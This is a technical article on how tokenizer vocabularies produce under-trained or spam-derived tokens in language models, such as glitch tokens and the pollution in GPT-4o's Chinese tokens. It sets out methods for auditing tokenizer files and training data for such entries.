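A log-probability of −13.5 is a probability of about 1 in 730,000, and −27.4 is about 1 in 800 billion. The 80% for SGD reflects unfinished training, since SGD has no such bias. Nobody has yet shown how much the bias matters in large models, which often train on batches of millions of tokens. With a batch of 4 million tokens and β₂ = 0.95, κ exceeds 1 only for tokens rarer than about 1 in 80 million, though the junk entries in a vocabulary may well be that rare. Fine-tuning often uses much smaller batches, so the problem would affect more of the vocabulary there.

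Adam also shifts the output vectors of the whole vocabulary together. Their gradients add up to zero at each prediction, so SGD leaves their average unchanged. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, show that Adam breaks this balance because it gives each token's update its own divisor. In their smaller GPT-2-style models, the average vector was 63–82% as long as a typical individual vector. When they made all tokens share one divisor, this fell to 1–3%. Shifting every output vector equally doesn't change an untied model's predictions, because it adds the same number to every score, which leaves the softmax unchanged. But it makes the vectors of ordinary and unseen tokens point in more similar directions.

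### Tied embeddings

With tied embeddings, a token has one vector for both input and output, and training updates it at every prediction, even if the token never occurs. If the token later appears in a prompt, the network receives a vector that was trained only to give the token a low score. Other unseen tokens have similar vectors, so the network may have trouble telling them apart. Tying also removes the distinction between rows that training updates and rows it leaves unchanged.

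The output side strongly influences common tokens too. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. After a linear transformation to align the matrices, the tied vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied model's output vectors and 0.53 with its input vectors (1 means the same direction). The two versions were trained on different editions of the dataset, but GPT-Neo and Pythia, which share their training data, showed a similar pattern. In the tied model, gradients from the output side were much larger early in training, and scaling up the input gradients reduced the bias towards the output side.

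| Embeddings and weight decay | Input vector of an unseen token | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Untied, decay on every row | Shrinks towards zero | OLMo v1.7 |
| Untied, decay only on rows in use | Keeps its random starting value | GPT-NeoX, Pythia |
| Untied, no decay on embeddings | Keeps its random starting value | OLMo v1 |
| Tied | Moves in the common direction of unseen output vectors | GPT-2, Gemma |

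Untied embeddings are now more common in models with several billion parameters. Lopardo and colleagues list Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 as examples. Alibaba's Qwen3 family has tied embeddings in models with up to 4 billion parameters and untied ones in those with 8 billion or more, so the same token can have different faults in two sizes of one model.

### Padded, reserved and added rows

Some rows of the embedding matrices are padding and have no usable token from the start, such as GPT-J's 143 dummy entries. A padded row is never the correct next token during training, so its output vector moves in the same direction as those of other unseen tokens. This can cause trouble if a token added to the tokenizer later gets the ID of a padded row, because its output vector has already been trained over many steps to make that token unlikely.

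Tokens reserved for later use have the same problem. After a developer assigns one a purpose, the model still has to be trained on enough examples that contain it, and that training has to update the embedding matrices. Some fine-tuning methods freeze those matrices to save memory, so the reserved token keeps its old vectors.

Extending a vocabulary for a new language or subject creates larger numbers of untrained rows. The common method is to train a second tokenizer on the new text and append the tokens that the first one lacks. Purason, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* that many of these tokens don't fit the existing merge rules. If a tokenizer already builds "information" from "inform" and "ation", for example, adding "infor" and "mation" has no effect on that word. They tested this method on four tokenizers and 70 languages, adding 1,000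 to 32,000 tokens. On average, 3.6% to 10.5% of the new tokens were unreachable through merges, and the share grew with the number added. Continuing the original BPE training on the new text produced no unreachable tokens.

Some tokenizers, including Llama 3's, skip the merge rules when a whole chunk matches a vocabulary entry, so they may still produce a few of the tokens that the merge rules cannot. The rest never appear in tokenized text, so they occupy embedding rows that the model cannot learn to interpret through further training.

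New rows also need starting values. A random input vector contains no information about the token. A small random output vector gives the token a score near zero in any context, which may be far too high relative to other tokens. In Kar's small Adam-trained model with β₂ = 0.95, the average score across the vocabulary had drifted to about −47.

A common alternative is to average the vectors of the pieces the old tokenizer split the string into. If a new token replaces "inform" and "ation", its input vector starts halfway between theirs. Its output score in any context starts as the average of their two scores, because the score is a dot product. This keeps the score on a normal scale, but the average can still be a poor guess, and it will be worse if one of the pieces was under-trained.

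Two 2024 studies cited by Purason and colleagues, one by Tejaswi and colleagues and the other by Csaki and colleagues, found that averaging performed competitively with other initialization methods. Tejaswi and colleagues also found that larger extensions need longer training. Some entries remain poor even after further training. Rakuten 7B, a Japanese adaptation of Mistral's model, has a vocabulary extended from 32,000 to 48,000 tokens. *Fishing for Magikarp* found that the new tokens' rows still formed a separate cluster, and that a few were under-trained fragments, such as the last four characters of 早稲田大学 (Waseda University).

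### How the model behaves

The two vectors explain why a model may be unable to repeat an under-trained token. The output vector gives the token a very low score. The model could still write the same string with smaller tokens, but that requires information about the spelling, which the input vector doesn't contain.

Softmax still has to assign the probability to other tokens, so the model often substitutes another word, as ChatGPT did when it replaced " SolidGoldMagikarp" with "distribute". The substitute depends on the rest of the prompt and on how the later layers respond to a vector they were never trained on, so the token's vectors don't predict it.

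*Fishing for Magikarp* reports other effects in commercial models from 2024 and earlier. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o altered some strings and then failed to distinguish the original from their own wrong version. At other times their output degenerated into repetition, which can sustain itself because each wrong token becomes part of the input for the next prediction. In GPT-4o, the Chinese character 頃 appeared to trigger the end-of-text marker. Mistral's "large" model sometimes responded to problem tokens with internal markers, including one for tool calls.

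The same tokens may do little harm in the middle of ordinary text. A LessWrong user inserted a long run of "ÃÂ" into the prompt "Paris is the capital of". With or without the junk, one of GPT-2's two continuations called Paris the capital of France. The user suggested that the model learns to give stray usernames, spam and encoding errors little weight because they rarely help to predict the next word. The strange behaviour was most noticeable when the rest of the prompt was about the token, as in a question about the nature of "ertodd", a fragment of " petertodd".

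Some tokens had an effect even in running text. With "ertodd" in the sentence about Paris, two of three continuations turned to cryptocurrency, which fits the name's association with a Bitcoin developer. These are only a few samples from a weak model, and one clean continuation gave Paris a population of 6.5 billion. The explanation also applies best to junk the model has seen before. The "ÃÂ" runs occur thousands of times in OpenWebText, so GPT-2 could have learned to ignore them, but it could not have learned to ignore a token that never appeared in training. Still, the observation suggests that prompts requiring exact copying, such as those about usernames, file names or database values, are more likely to expose a bad token than ordinary conversation.

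### Well-trained tokens in unfamiliar pairs

A common token can still fail next to an unfamiliar neighbour. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (EMNLP, November 2025) with partial UTF-8 tokens, which need a neighbour to complete a character.

One tokenizer splits the string サーミ能 in the middle of the character ミ, whose three bytes are E3, 83 and 9F in hexadecimal. The first token contains サー and the bytes E3 83, and the second contains 9F and 能. The bytes E3 83 can begin 64 characters, so the first token is ambiguous without the second. Jang and colleagues suspected that models rely heavily on familiar neighbouring tokens to interpret tokens like these.

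To test this, they searched each vocabulary for pairs of partial tokens that together formed valid text. They kept only pairs that the tokenizer produced when given the resulting string. They also required each string to mix writing systems, such as Hebrew and Korean, because such strings were unlikely to occur in training. They called these pairs "improbable bigrams". Llama 3.1 had 1,224 partial tokens and about 71,000 possible pairs before the restriction to mixed scripts.

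To exclude under-training as the cause, the researchers ranked each vocabulary by signs of training in the embedding vectors and discarded the lower half. For comparison, they replaced both tokens in each pair with complete tokens of nearly the same rank. They then gave each model four prompts that should lead it to repeat the phrase, and counted a phrase as a failure only if the model got it wrong in all four.

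In a second experiment, they kept the original strings but split them at character boundaries before tokenising. The example above became サー, ミ and 能, so no token crossed the edge of a character.

| Model | Failures, partial tokens | Failures, complete tokens of similar rank | Failures, original text split at character boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
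| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

Each figure is based on 100 phrases, except Mistral Nemo's, which is based on 71. The models had more trouble with partial tokens than with complete ones, but that comparison uses different strings, and some might be harder to repeat. The second experiment removes this difference by splitting the same string into tokens in two ways, so the text is equally rare in both versions and only the token IDs change. The new split helped, which suggests that the odd mixture of scripts was not the whole problem.

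Four of the five models made fewer errors with the new split, even though it was longer and they probably hadn't been trained on that sequence, since the tokenizer would never have produced it from ordinary input. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found more generally that language models handle valid but unusual splits of text well, which makes it less surprising that the change did little harm.

Command R was the exception. Of its 100 phrases, 81 combined Hebrew and Korean, so Jang and colleagues tested whether this combination was the reason. They built 38 Hebrew–Korean phrases from Llama 3.1's vocabulary and tested that model on them. The new split reduced its failures from 32 to 20, so the combination alone does not explain Command R's result. They found no clear cause. The 20 remaining failures, and EXAONE's 50%, suggest that unusual text can be difficult even when tokens begin and end at character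 boundaries. But in Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral Nemo, most of the original failures came from the way the tokenizer split the text.

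## Auditing the tokenizer file by itself

The quickest checks need only the tokenizer file, which is a few megabytes for most open models. A laptop can run them on a vocabulary of 200,000 entries in minutes. They can prove that an entry is unreachable or show that it looks like junk, but they cannot show how a model behaves when the entry appears in its input. The checks below are ordered from those that give a definite answer to those that need human judgement.

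### The round trip

The auditor decodes each ID to its string, encodes the string again, and checks whether the same single ID comes back. If it doesn't, the tokenizer encodes that string differently and the token is unreachable. Land and Bartolo used this test in *Fishing for Magikarp* to find the emoji entries in Command R and three entries in the Yi vocabulary for Chinese phrases that include 毛泽东 (Mao Zedong).

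The auditor has to set partial UTF-8 tokens aside first, because they fail the test even when the tokenizer uses them. For example, a token may consist of the bytes E3 83, which are the first two of the three bytes in many Japanese characters. A decoder cannot turn an incomplete character into text, so it usually substitutes the replacement character, "�". Encoding "�" gives the IDs for that symbol's own bytes, EF BF BD, instead of the original ID, even if the token appears constantly in Japanese text. Checking whether a token's raw bytes are valid UTF-8 is a safer way to find these tokens than searching the decoded strings for "�", since a vocabulary may have a legitimate entry for that symbol.

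Some of the partial tokens are single bytes that no text can produce. UTF-8 writes a character as one to four bytes, and the first byte determines how many follow. The highest character number in Unicode is 10FFFF in hexadecimal, and its encoding starts with F4. The bytes F5 to FF could only start characters beyond that limit, so they never appear in valid text. C0 and C1 never appear either, because they could only start a two-byte version of an ASCII character, which the standard forbids. These are the 13 dead values in GPT-2's vocabulary. Some vocabularies leave them out and include only the other 243 single bytes, which are all usable. Dead bytes don't harm users, and an auditor can later use them as examples of rows that the model certainly never trained on as input.

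For the other partial tokens, the auditor can look for a neighbouring token that completes the character. If the tokenizer encodes the resulting string as the same two tokens, both are reachable. Jang and colleagues used this condition when collecting their improbable bigrams.

Some entries that fail are harmless duplicates. The Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral vocabularies have an entry for every byte as well as entries for ordinary characters, so a letter such as "A" has two IDs. The tokenizer always uses the character entry, so the byte entry fails the round trip.

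The software's settings can also cause false alarms. Many tokenizers add a start-of-text marker by default, so two IDs come back instead of one. Llama 2's tokenizer puts a space in front of its input, which turns a word ending such as "ing" into a different token. Some decoders remove spaces before punctuation, which changes the string before the second half of the test. If thousands of ordinary-looking tokens fail, the auditor should check the settings before concluding that the vocabulary is at fault.

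Passing this test shows only that the tokenizer produces the token when its string stands alone. Some tokenizers, such as Llama 3's, can bypass the merge rules when a whole chunk matches a token, so a token can pass and still never appear inside a longer word. The test also doesn't show whether a model saw the token often enough in training. For example, " SolidGoldMagikarp" passes even though it is a known undertrained token.

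### Two versions of the same tokenizer

If developers supply both a fast and a slow tokenizer, the auditor runs the same strings through both and lists every difference. The strings should include the whole vocabulary, which would expose a fault like StableLM2's digit-splitting error. They should also include a page of awkward text containing long numbers, HTML tags, emoji, tabs, Windows line breaks, runs of spaces and several scripts, because some faults appear only when pieces are adjacent.

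This comparison misses any fault that both versions share. If there is only one version, the auditor can compare it with the software that will run the model in production, or with an older release of the same library.

The auditor should list special tokens separately from other unreachable tokens, because developers often block them in user input on purpose. *Fishing for Magikarp* does this, identifying special tokens by their angle or square brackets. The auditor should encode each one twice, once with the setting for trusted text and once with the setting for user text. A conversation marker should become a single ID in trusted text and ordinary characters in user text, although OpenAI's tiktoken library by default stops with an error when the input contains such a marker. An HTML tag that developers added as a normal entry should become a single ID with either setting.

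### Sorting by length

The remaining checks are for finding entries that work but probably shouldn't be in the vocabulary. The simplest is to sort the vocabulary by length and read the longest entries.

BPE builds a long token through a chain of merges, and the last merge happens only if the complete string is frequent enough. If the final merges in a training run happen at a count of 1,000, every token in the vocabulary occurred at least 1,000 times in exactly that form when BPE created it. People rarely repeat a nine-character phrase that often without changing it. Advertisements, copyright notices, page templates and variable names repeat exactly, so they are over-represented among the longest tokens. One Chinese news page in mC4, a public collection of multilingual web text, repeats the name of a gambling game 67 times at the top and bottom of an otherwise normal article.

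The method works especially well for Chinese. Pre-tokenisation splits English at every space, so an advertisement for free videos leaves only the tokens for "free" and "videos", which are ordinary words. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a whole slogan can stay in one chunk and become one token. Because English slogans are split up, a clean-looking list of English tokens is weak evidence that the English text was clean.

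The auditor should sort tokens by length within each script, counting characters rather than bytes. Six characters is long for Chinese and short for English, and in a combined list, rows of spaces and hyphens from program code would rank first. Grouping by script is reliable because Unicode assigns every character to one. Guessing a token's language is much less reliable. A commenter on *OpenAI's Chinese problem* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, went through someone else's lists of long GPT-4o tokens by language. The detection software had classified "understandably" and "undergraduate" as German, and "adipiscing", from the lorem ipsum placeholder text, as Italian.

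The best-known use of length sorting came the day after OpenAI released GPT-4o with a new vocabulary, o200k, on 13 May 2024. On 14 May, Tianle Cai, a PhD student at Princeton, posted the vocabulary's 100 longest Chinese tokens on GitHub. His script decodes every ID and records the length of the string, and the user leavyli keeps a copy of it. According to MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o’s Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024), only three of the 100 were common enough for everyday conversation, and the rest came from gambling or pornography. The longest was an advertisement for free Japanese pornographic videos. A follow-up by the same reporter, quoted by Language Log, put the number from spam sites at "more than 90". It also mentioned tokens for "People's Republic of China" and "socialism with Chinese characteristics", so "more than 90" is probably the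 safer figure.

MIT Technology Review traced the phrases to a known trick in which spammers insert advertisements into unrelated websites so that the advertisements appear in search results. Google had indexed a search page of the US National Institutes of Health that contained the name of a Chinese pornography site, and the same name appeared in at least five GPT-4o tokens. Cai said that the tokenizer's training text was not clean, and that OpenAI might not have filtered the Chinese part properly. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions before publication.

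However, the longest tokens are weak evidence about the data as a whole. The Language Log post claimed that such phrases made up 90% of the language used to train the model, which doesn't follow from their making up 90 of the 100 longest tokens. Readers objected that spammers often repeat long phrases, so their share of the longest tokens will be far larger than their share of the documents.

Long tokens can also be ordinary text. An X user had reported similar spam among the Korean tokens, but one of the same readers found that most of the longest were formal verb endings and English words written in Korean letters. The long entries in Llama 2's vocabulary include foreign words such as " Mediabestanden", Dutch for "media files". That token is under-trained, but its length doesn't distinguish it from long words the model handles well. Missing a short broken token is a worse error, because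 nobody reads the bottom of a list sorted by length. Llama 3's "krvldkf", for example, has seven letters, fewer than thousands of ordinary English words.

### Labelling a whole vocabulary

Reading 100 tokens is easy, but a Chinese model may have nearly 30,000 Chinese tokens. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out to label them systematically in *Speculating LLMs’ Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*. They defined a polluted Chinese token as one whose content is undesirable, uncommon or useless by the standards of mainstream Chinese, and divided such tokens into adult content, online gambling, online games, online video and anomalous phrases. The definition covers more than spam, since one of their anomalous examples is a stock phrase from Chinese websites that asks visitors to leave something for the page's owner.

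Twelve native speakers, six of them with doctorates, labelled GPT-4o's tokens with the help of search results. They needed the searches because a token's text can be misleading. For example, 青青草 means "green grass", but it is also the name of pornographic software. It has only three characters, so it would not stand out in a list sorted by length.

For other vocabularies, the researchers built an automatic detector. They fine-tuned GLM-4-32B, an open Chinese model with few polluted tokens of its own, on 3,920 labelled tokens, keeping a fifth of them for validation. For each new token, the detector receives the definitions and the top ten Google results and assigns the token one category. The study covers nine vocabularies and counts tokens of more than two Chinese characters. The table's totals for GPT-4o and the others are calculated from the published percentages.

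| Vocabulary | Long Chinese tokens (approx.) | Labelled polluted | Adult content or gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (o200k) | 1,660 | 773 (46.6%) | 678 |
| BLOOM | 7,000 | 118 (1.7%) | 8 |
| Qwen2 to Qwen3 | 4,800 | 48 (1.0%) | 14 |
| GLM4 | 7,600 | 19 (0.25%) | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10,000 | 17 (0.17%) | 6 |
| Llama 3 and MiniCPM (each) | 104 | 6 (5.8%) | 2 |
| Gemma 1 and 2 | 1,250 | 1 (0.08%) | 0 |
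| GPT-4 (cl100k) | not given | 0 | 0 |

In the conference proceedings version, Zhang and colleagues put the share of pornography and gambling in GPT-4o's long Chinese tokens at "more than 23%". But the counts in their table give 41% (678 of about 1,660), and they changed the figure to "more than 40%" in a revised version. The lower figure probably refers to a different set of tokens. Of the 3,920 tokens used for the detector, including those with only two characters, 912 (23.3%) were in one of the five polluted categories.

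Human labels support the GPT-4o row, but the small counts for other models depend on the detector. Many of the detector's labels look wrong. The six "adult" tokens in DeepSeek-V3 include the ordinary phrases for "sex life" and "sexual disease" and the word for "yellow", which can also mean pornographic. DeepSeek-V3's anomalous tokens include 亚里士多, a leftover fragment containing the first four characters of Aristotle's name, and GLM4's include a line from recipes about heating vegetable oil in a pan. Qwen's list is more convincing, with several gambling games and advertisements for unlicensed servers of an online role-playing game. An auditor could use such a detector to shorten the list, but a Chinese speaker would still have to read what remains.

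The zero for GPT-4 may indicate clean training text, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, but the small number of Chinese tokens in its vocabulary could explain it equally well. An analysis on GitHub found only 867 Chinese, Japanese and Korean tokens in the whole cl100k vocabulary, so there was little room for spam phrases.

They also asked OpenAI's models to repeat and explain the tokens. GPT-4o repeated 96% of normal Chinese tokens correctly but only 54% of the polluted ones. GPT-4-turbo, which encodes the same strings with smaller tokens, repeated all the strings in both groups correctly, so the strings are not hard to copy. Both models found explaining them harder. GPT-4-turbo's score fell from 86% on normal tokens to 72% on polluted ones, while GPT-4o's fell from 88% to 44%. Because GPT-4-turbo's score also fell, part of GPT-4o's larger drop may come from the obscure content. These results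 alone do not settle whether the model saw the spam in training, which would require examining its weights.

Zhang and colleagues found the o200k vocabulary unchanged in GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, the o-series reasoning models and, in August 2025, GPT-5. Docs.rs' *tiktoken-rs 0.11.0*, the documentation of an independent tokenizer library, assigns the whole GPT-5 series to o200k. Jain (2026), in *tiktoken 0.14.0*, the page for the August 2026 release of OpenAI's own library, still uses o200k in the sample code. The 2024 entries remained in use for several generations after GPT-4o, though the sample code does not establish which vocabulary OpenAI's latest models use.

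### From token IDs to web pages

BPE creates frequent tokens first, so an ID number is a rough guide to how common a string was in the tokenizer's training text. Zhang and colleagues tried to turn this into an estimate of how much polluted text a company had used. They trained tokenizers on four public datasets, counted every token, and fitted the curve

F(i) = eᵃ · iᵇ

where F(i) is the frequency of the token with ID *i*, and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line. The points scatter widely around it, so the researchers fitted one line through the median and two others near the lower and upper edges.

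The researchers tested whether the edges from one dataset also fit another. In most combinations, more than 96% of polluted tokens fell between the edges. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had placed the edges so that about 99% of points would lie inside. For Dolma, the edges taken from the other three datasets covered only 60% to 69%. In a more demanding test, they used the median line to estimate that 3.13% of the Chinese text in mC4 was polluted. A direct count gave 2.14%.

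The researchers then applied the curve to the Chinese name of a Japanese adult-film actress, which is token 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary. They estimated from the curve that the name made up 0.000085% of the Chinese text. The name makes up about 0.017% of the content of pages that mention it in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that such pages made up 0.5% of the Chinese text. As a check, the researchers mixed such pages into The Pile at 0.5% and trained a new tokenizer, which gave the name the ID 181,497, close to the real one.

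The 0.5% estimate assumes that GPT-4o's data has a frequency curve like that of the public datasets, and that its pages with the name resemble those in Common Crawl. The check reuses a public dataset and Common Crawl pages, so it doesn't test either assumption independently. It also changes what the percentage refers to, since The Pile is mostly English and the estimate was a share of Chinese text. Most importantly, the token IDs reflect the text used to train the tokenizer, and OpenAI may have filtered the model's training text differently. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify the result without OpenAI's data.

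One of their conclusions does not hold up. They report that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as 您好, a polite "hello", which is token 188,633. The two IDs differ by only 1.4%, so any reasonable curve relating ID to frequency implies that the two strings are about equally common. The formula for text shares multiplies each token's frequency by its size in bytes. The name has 15 bytes and the greeting has 6, which alone gives a factor of 2.5. The name may therefore take up more of the text, but the IDs suggest it occurs about as often as the greeting.

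An auditor can use token IDs to tell a fairly common string from one that barely made it into the vocabulary, but IDs are too crude to measure the share of bad pages in a company's data.

### Comparing ID numbers

Token IDs are more useful for finding leftover fragments. In GPT-2's vocabulary, " TheNitrome" is 42089 and " TheNitromeFan" is 42090. The IDs are consecutive because BPE made the fragment in one merge and used it in the next.

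To see what this implies, suppose BPE creates a fragment when its pair occurs *c*₁ times, and later joins it to something else in *c*₂ places to make a longer token, the parent. The fragment is then left in *c*₁ − *c*₂ places. The count needed to win a merge never rises during training, and by merge 40,000 it falls very slowly. If the parent comes directly after the fragment, *c*₂ is therefore almost equal to *c*₁, and almost nothing is left. With frequency roughly inversely proportional to merge number, the share of the fragment that lies outside its parent is about

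1 − m₁ / m₂

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the merge numbers of the fragment and the parent. For " TheNitrome" this gives 0.002%.

The numbers must be close in relative terms, because counts fall steeply at the start of training. In the corpus of "hug", "pug" and "hugs", BPE's first two merges created "ug" and "hug", yet a quarter of the occurrences of "ug" were outside "hug".

The check can miss a fragment with several parents. In GPT-2, " practition" comes more than 6,000 places before its first parent, " practitioners", and the formula gives an estimate of 27% for its uses outside that word. Most of those uses became part of " practitioner" another 8,000 merges later. Adding up the estimated shares of all the parents would catch this case, but the sum is also large for useful word stems with many endings. The check may also miss a fragment made near the end of training if training stopped before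 BPE could build its parent.

The Qwen, Llama 3 and GLM4 vocabularies combine cl100k with other entries, so their IDs do not follow a single training run, and the auditor has to treat each part separately. A token that contains another token's string was not necessarily built from it, since BPE can build a long token from different pieces. The list of merge rules shows which pieces were used. A fragment that was rare in the tokenizer's training text could still be common in the model's.

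A simpler comparison is to look for long tokens contained in even longer ones. Land and Bartolo did this with the tokenizer that Anthropic had published for Claude 2 and found candidates such as "TrileptonPatTuple" (inside "TrileptonPatTupleMC") and "BFrontend" (inside "DVBFrontend"). Claude 2.1 mishandled some of the candidates, which they had found without access to its weights. None caused problems in the Claude 3 models, which apparently had a different tokenizer.

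### The whole pass in pseudocode

The function `order` returns a token's position in the list of merge rules. The cut-offs of 100 tokens, four characters and 0.99 are arbitrary, and an auditor with more time can loosen them.

```
for id in vocabulary:
    raw = bytes of id
    if id is a special token:
        if encode(text of id, as user input) == [id]:
            report "users can type this marker"
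        continue
    if raw is one of the bytes C0, C1, F5 to FF:
        report "dead byte"; continue
    if raw is not valid UTF-8:
        report "partial character, check separately"; continue

    s = text of raw
    if encode(s) != [id]:
        report "unreachable"
    if fast_encode(s) != slow_encode(s):
        report "versions differ"
    add s to the list for its script

for line in sample of awkward text:
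    if fast_encode(line) != slow_encode(line):
        report "versions differ on this line"

for script in scripts:
    print the 100 longest strings for a reader

for rule (left + right -> parent) in merge rules:
    for part in (left, right):
        if part came from a merge and has at least 4 characters:
            if order(part) / order(parent) > 0.99:
                report "probable fragment"
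```

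## Counting tokens in the training data and checking where they come from

Developers who have the model's training data can count how often each token appears in it by running the finished tokenizer over the text. The tokenizer file alone gives only a rough indication of these frequencies. Counting doesn't require a trained model, so developers can do it before paying for the training run.

### Which count to use

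BPE training produces a count for every token, but that count can be too high because later merges may absorb many of the occurrences, as they did with all 20 copies of "ug" in the small corpus. Searching the text for a string can overcount for the same reason. GPT-2's vocabulary has an entry "oreAndOnline", which apparently occurs only inside "BuyableInstoreAndOnline". A search would find it there, but the model never receives it as a token because the longer string has its own entry. The shorter "oreAnd" still appears as a token in function names such as "IgnoreAndReturn".

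BPE counts also come from the tokenizer's training sample, which can be much smaller than the model's training data. *SantaCoder* (2023), which describes a small open code model, reports using about 2.6 GB of text for the tokenizer and 268 GB for the model. A project with 2.6 MB of text would make up 0.1% of such a sample, but only about 0.001% of the model's data if that text appears there just once.

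Developers rarely use each dataset exactly once. The StarCoder2 team, for example, repeated its data for four to five passes, according to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024). The auditor should therefore weight the counts:

Eᵢ = Σₖ wₖ cᵢₖ

Here cᵢₖ is the count of token *i* in dataset *k*, wₖ is the number of passes over that dataset, and Eᵢ is the number of times the token appears during training. Suppose a token occurs 40 times in an encyclopedia that the developers repeat three times, and 500 times in a web crawl of which they use a tenth. The token appears about 120 + 50 = 170 times during training, although its raw count in the two datasets is 540.

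Many developers store the training text as token IDs. These are the best thing to count because they record what the model received, including any effect of an older library version or different settings. Land and Bartolo used counts from OLMo v1.7's first pass through its data to check their method of ranking tokens by the model's weights. Ten trillion IDs at four bytes each take up 40 terabytes, which a machine can read in about 11 hours at one gigabyte per second.

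### Rare or absent

Counting a sample is cheaper, but a zero in a sample doesn't prove that the token is absent from the rest. If the sample contains a fraction *f* of the data and the token occurs *k* times in total, the chance of missing every occurrence is

(1 − f)ᵏ ≈ exp(−fk)

This falls to 5% when *fk* is about 3.

| Share of the data in the sample | Total count needed for a 95% chance of seeing the token |
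|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 95% | 1 |

A sample of 10 billion tokens from a 10-trillion-token dataset cannot distinguish an absent token from one that occurs 1,000 times. This is good enough for many purposes, because the auditor would want to test a token that occurs only once in every 10 billion anyway. But to call a token "untrained", the auditor needs to count the whole dataset.

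The formula also assumes that occurrences are independent, but junk tends to come in clumps. For example, the archive.org page with about 200,000 characters of "ÃÂ" has room for roughly 3,125 copies of GPT-2's 64-character token. A random 1% sample of documents has a 99% chance of missing the page. If the sample includes it, multiplying by 100 gives an estimate of 312,500 copies from this page alone. For a clumped token, *k* should be the number of documents that contain it, which may be one.

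### Measuring source concentration

The auditor therefore needs to know where the occurrences come from as well as how many there are. Three numbers are useful:

- the number of distinct documents that contain the token
- the share of occurrences that come from the largest source
- the effective number of sources, N = 1 / Σ sⱼ², where sⱼ is the share from source *j*

A source can be a document, a website or a code repository. The sum Σ sⱼ² is the chance that two occurrences picked at random, with replacement, come from the same source. Economists use the same sum to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. N equals the number of sources if they all contribute equally, and is close to 1 if one source contributes nearly everything.

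The table compares the 64-character token, which OpenWebText contains only on pages from archive.org, with two invented tokens that have the same count.

| Token | Occurrences | Sites | Largest share | Effective number of sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 garbled letters | 9,468 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Invented: 9,000 on one site, one each on 468 others | 9,468 | 469 | 95% | 1.1 |
| Invented: spread evenly | 9,468 | 500 | 0.2% | 500 |

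A frequency cut-off would pass all three tokens. Counting the sites each token appears on would catch the garbled string but pass the token in the middle row, which almost every reader would say belongs to one site.

Archive.org keeps copies of material from many places, so treating it as one source could make a token look concentrated even if many of the original authors used it. Counting by document avoids this problem, but this token is highly concentrated by that measure too. The page with 200,000 garbled characters would hold about a third of its occurrences, so the effective number of documents cannot exceed 1 / 0.33², or about 9.

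The effective number can never be larger than the token's count, so if a sample catches only 20 occurrences of the evenly spread token, the formula gives about 19 instead of 500. If the occurrences are a random sample, replacing Σ sⱼ² with Σ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)) removes this bias, where nⱼ is the count from source *j* and *n* is the total. The result is still very noisy when there are few occurrences.

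Keeping a separate count for every token on every website would take too much memory. An audit can instead assign the websites at random to 1,000 groups and count each token by group. For a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, this needs 200 million counters, or 800 MB at four bytes each. Sites in the same group are counted as one source, so the token on 500 sites would score about 330, but a token from a single site would still score 1.

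### Tracing StarCoder2's tokens

Outsiders can rarely find the document a strange token came from. StarCoder2 is an exception because its developers published the text they used to train the tokenizer, a small sample of The Stack v1, a public collection of source code. Land and Bartolo could therefore search this text for suspicious tokens. The model itself was trained on a newer collection, The Stack v2.

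Some of the tokens came from a single Java file that repeats a filler string. Others came from one document of base-64 strings, which encode binary data, such as images, as letters and digits. A third group came from a word list for Wordle, a five-letter word guessing game. In each case, one document was enough to add tokens to a vocabulary of 49,152.

The Java string is presumably the one that Chizhov and colleagues examined as token 48263. It looks like the name of a variable or function, and most of it is the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum dolor", written without spaces and with "ipsum" misspelled as "ipum". Because of the typo, the token would be useless even if another programmer used the same placeholder in a name. Many of the pieces BPE merged to build the token also look under-trained in the model's weights, so one file used up several places in the vocabulary.

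Chizhov and colleagues found similar tokens in their own experiment. "FHIR", "PHPFHIR" and "HPFHIRConstants" came from one PHP project, and "chord" and "chordie" from a repository called guitartools. To see how common such tokens are, they trained Java and Python tokenizers that would not merge any pair of tokens found in only one repository. Before its vocabulary of 32,768 tokens was full, the Java tokenizer skipped 3,755 pairs that were frequent enough to merge. The Python tokenizer skipped 1,678.

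The FHIR example also shows why the check needs the model's training data as well as the tokenizer's sample. FHIR is a widely used standard for exchanging health records, and "chord" is an ordinary English word, so their appearance in only one repository of a small sample doesn't prove that they are rare elsewhere. In this case, the trained model's embeddings gave further evidence that the tokens were under-trained.

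### Thresholds and false alarms

No single cut-off suits every dataset. Chizhov and colleagues tried minimums of 2, 5, 10 and 20 repositories per merge. When they raised the minimum to 30, BPE ran out of acceptable pairs before it filled the vocabulary. In a collection of millions of repositories, a minimum of 30 would be very low.

An auditor can reasonably start by listing every token that occurs at least 100 times and has more than half of its occurrences in one source. If a token's largest share is *s*, its effective number of sources is between 1/s and 1/s², so every token on this list has an effective number below 4. The auditor can then read the list and adjust the cut-off. Tokens with fewer than 100 occurrences belong on the separate list of rare tokens, however widely they are spread across sources.

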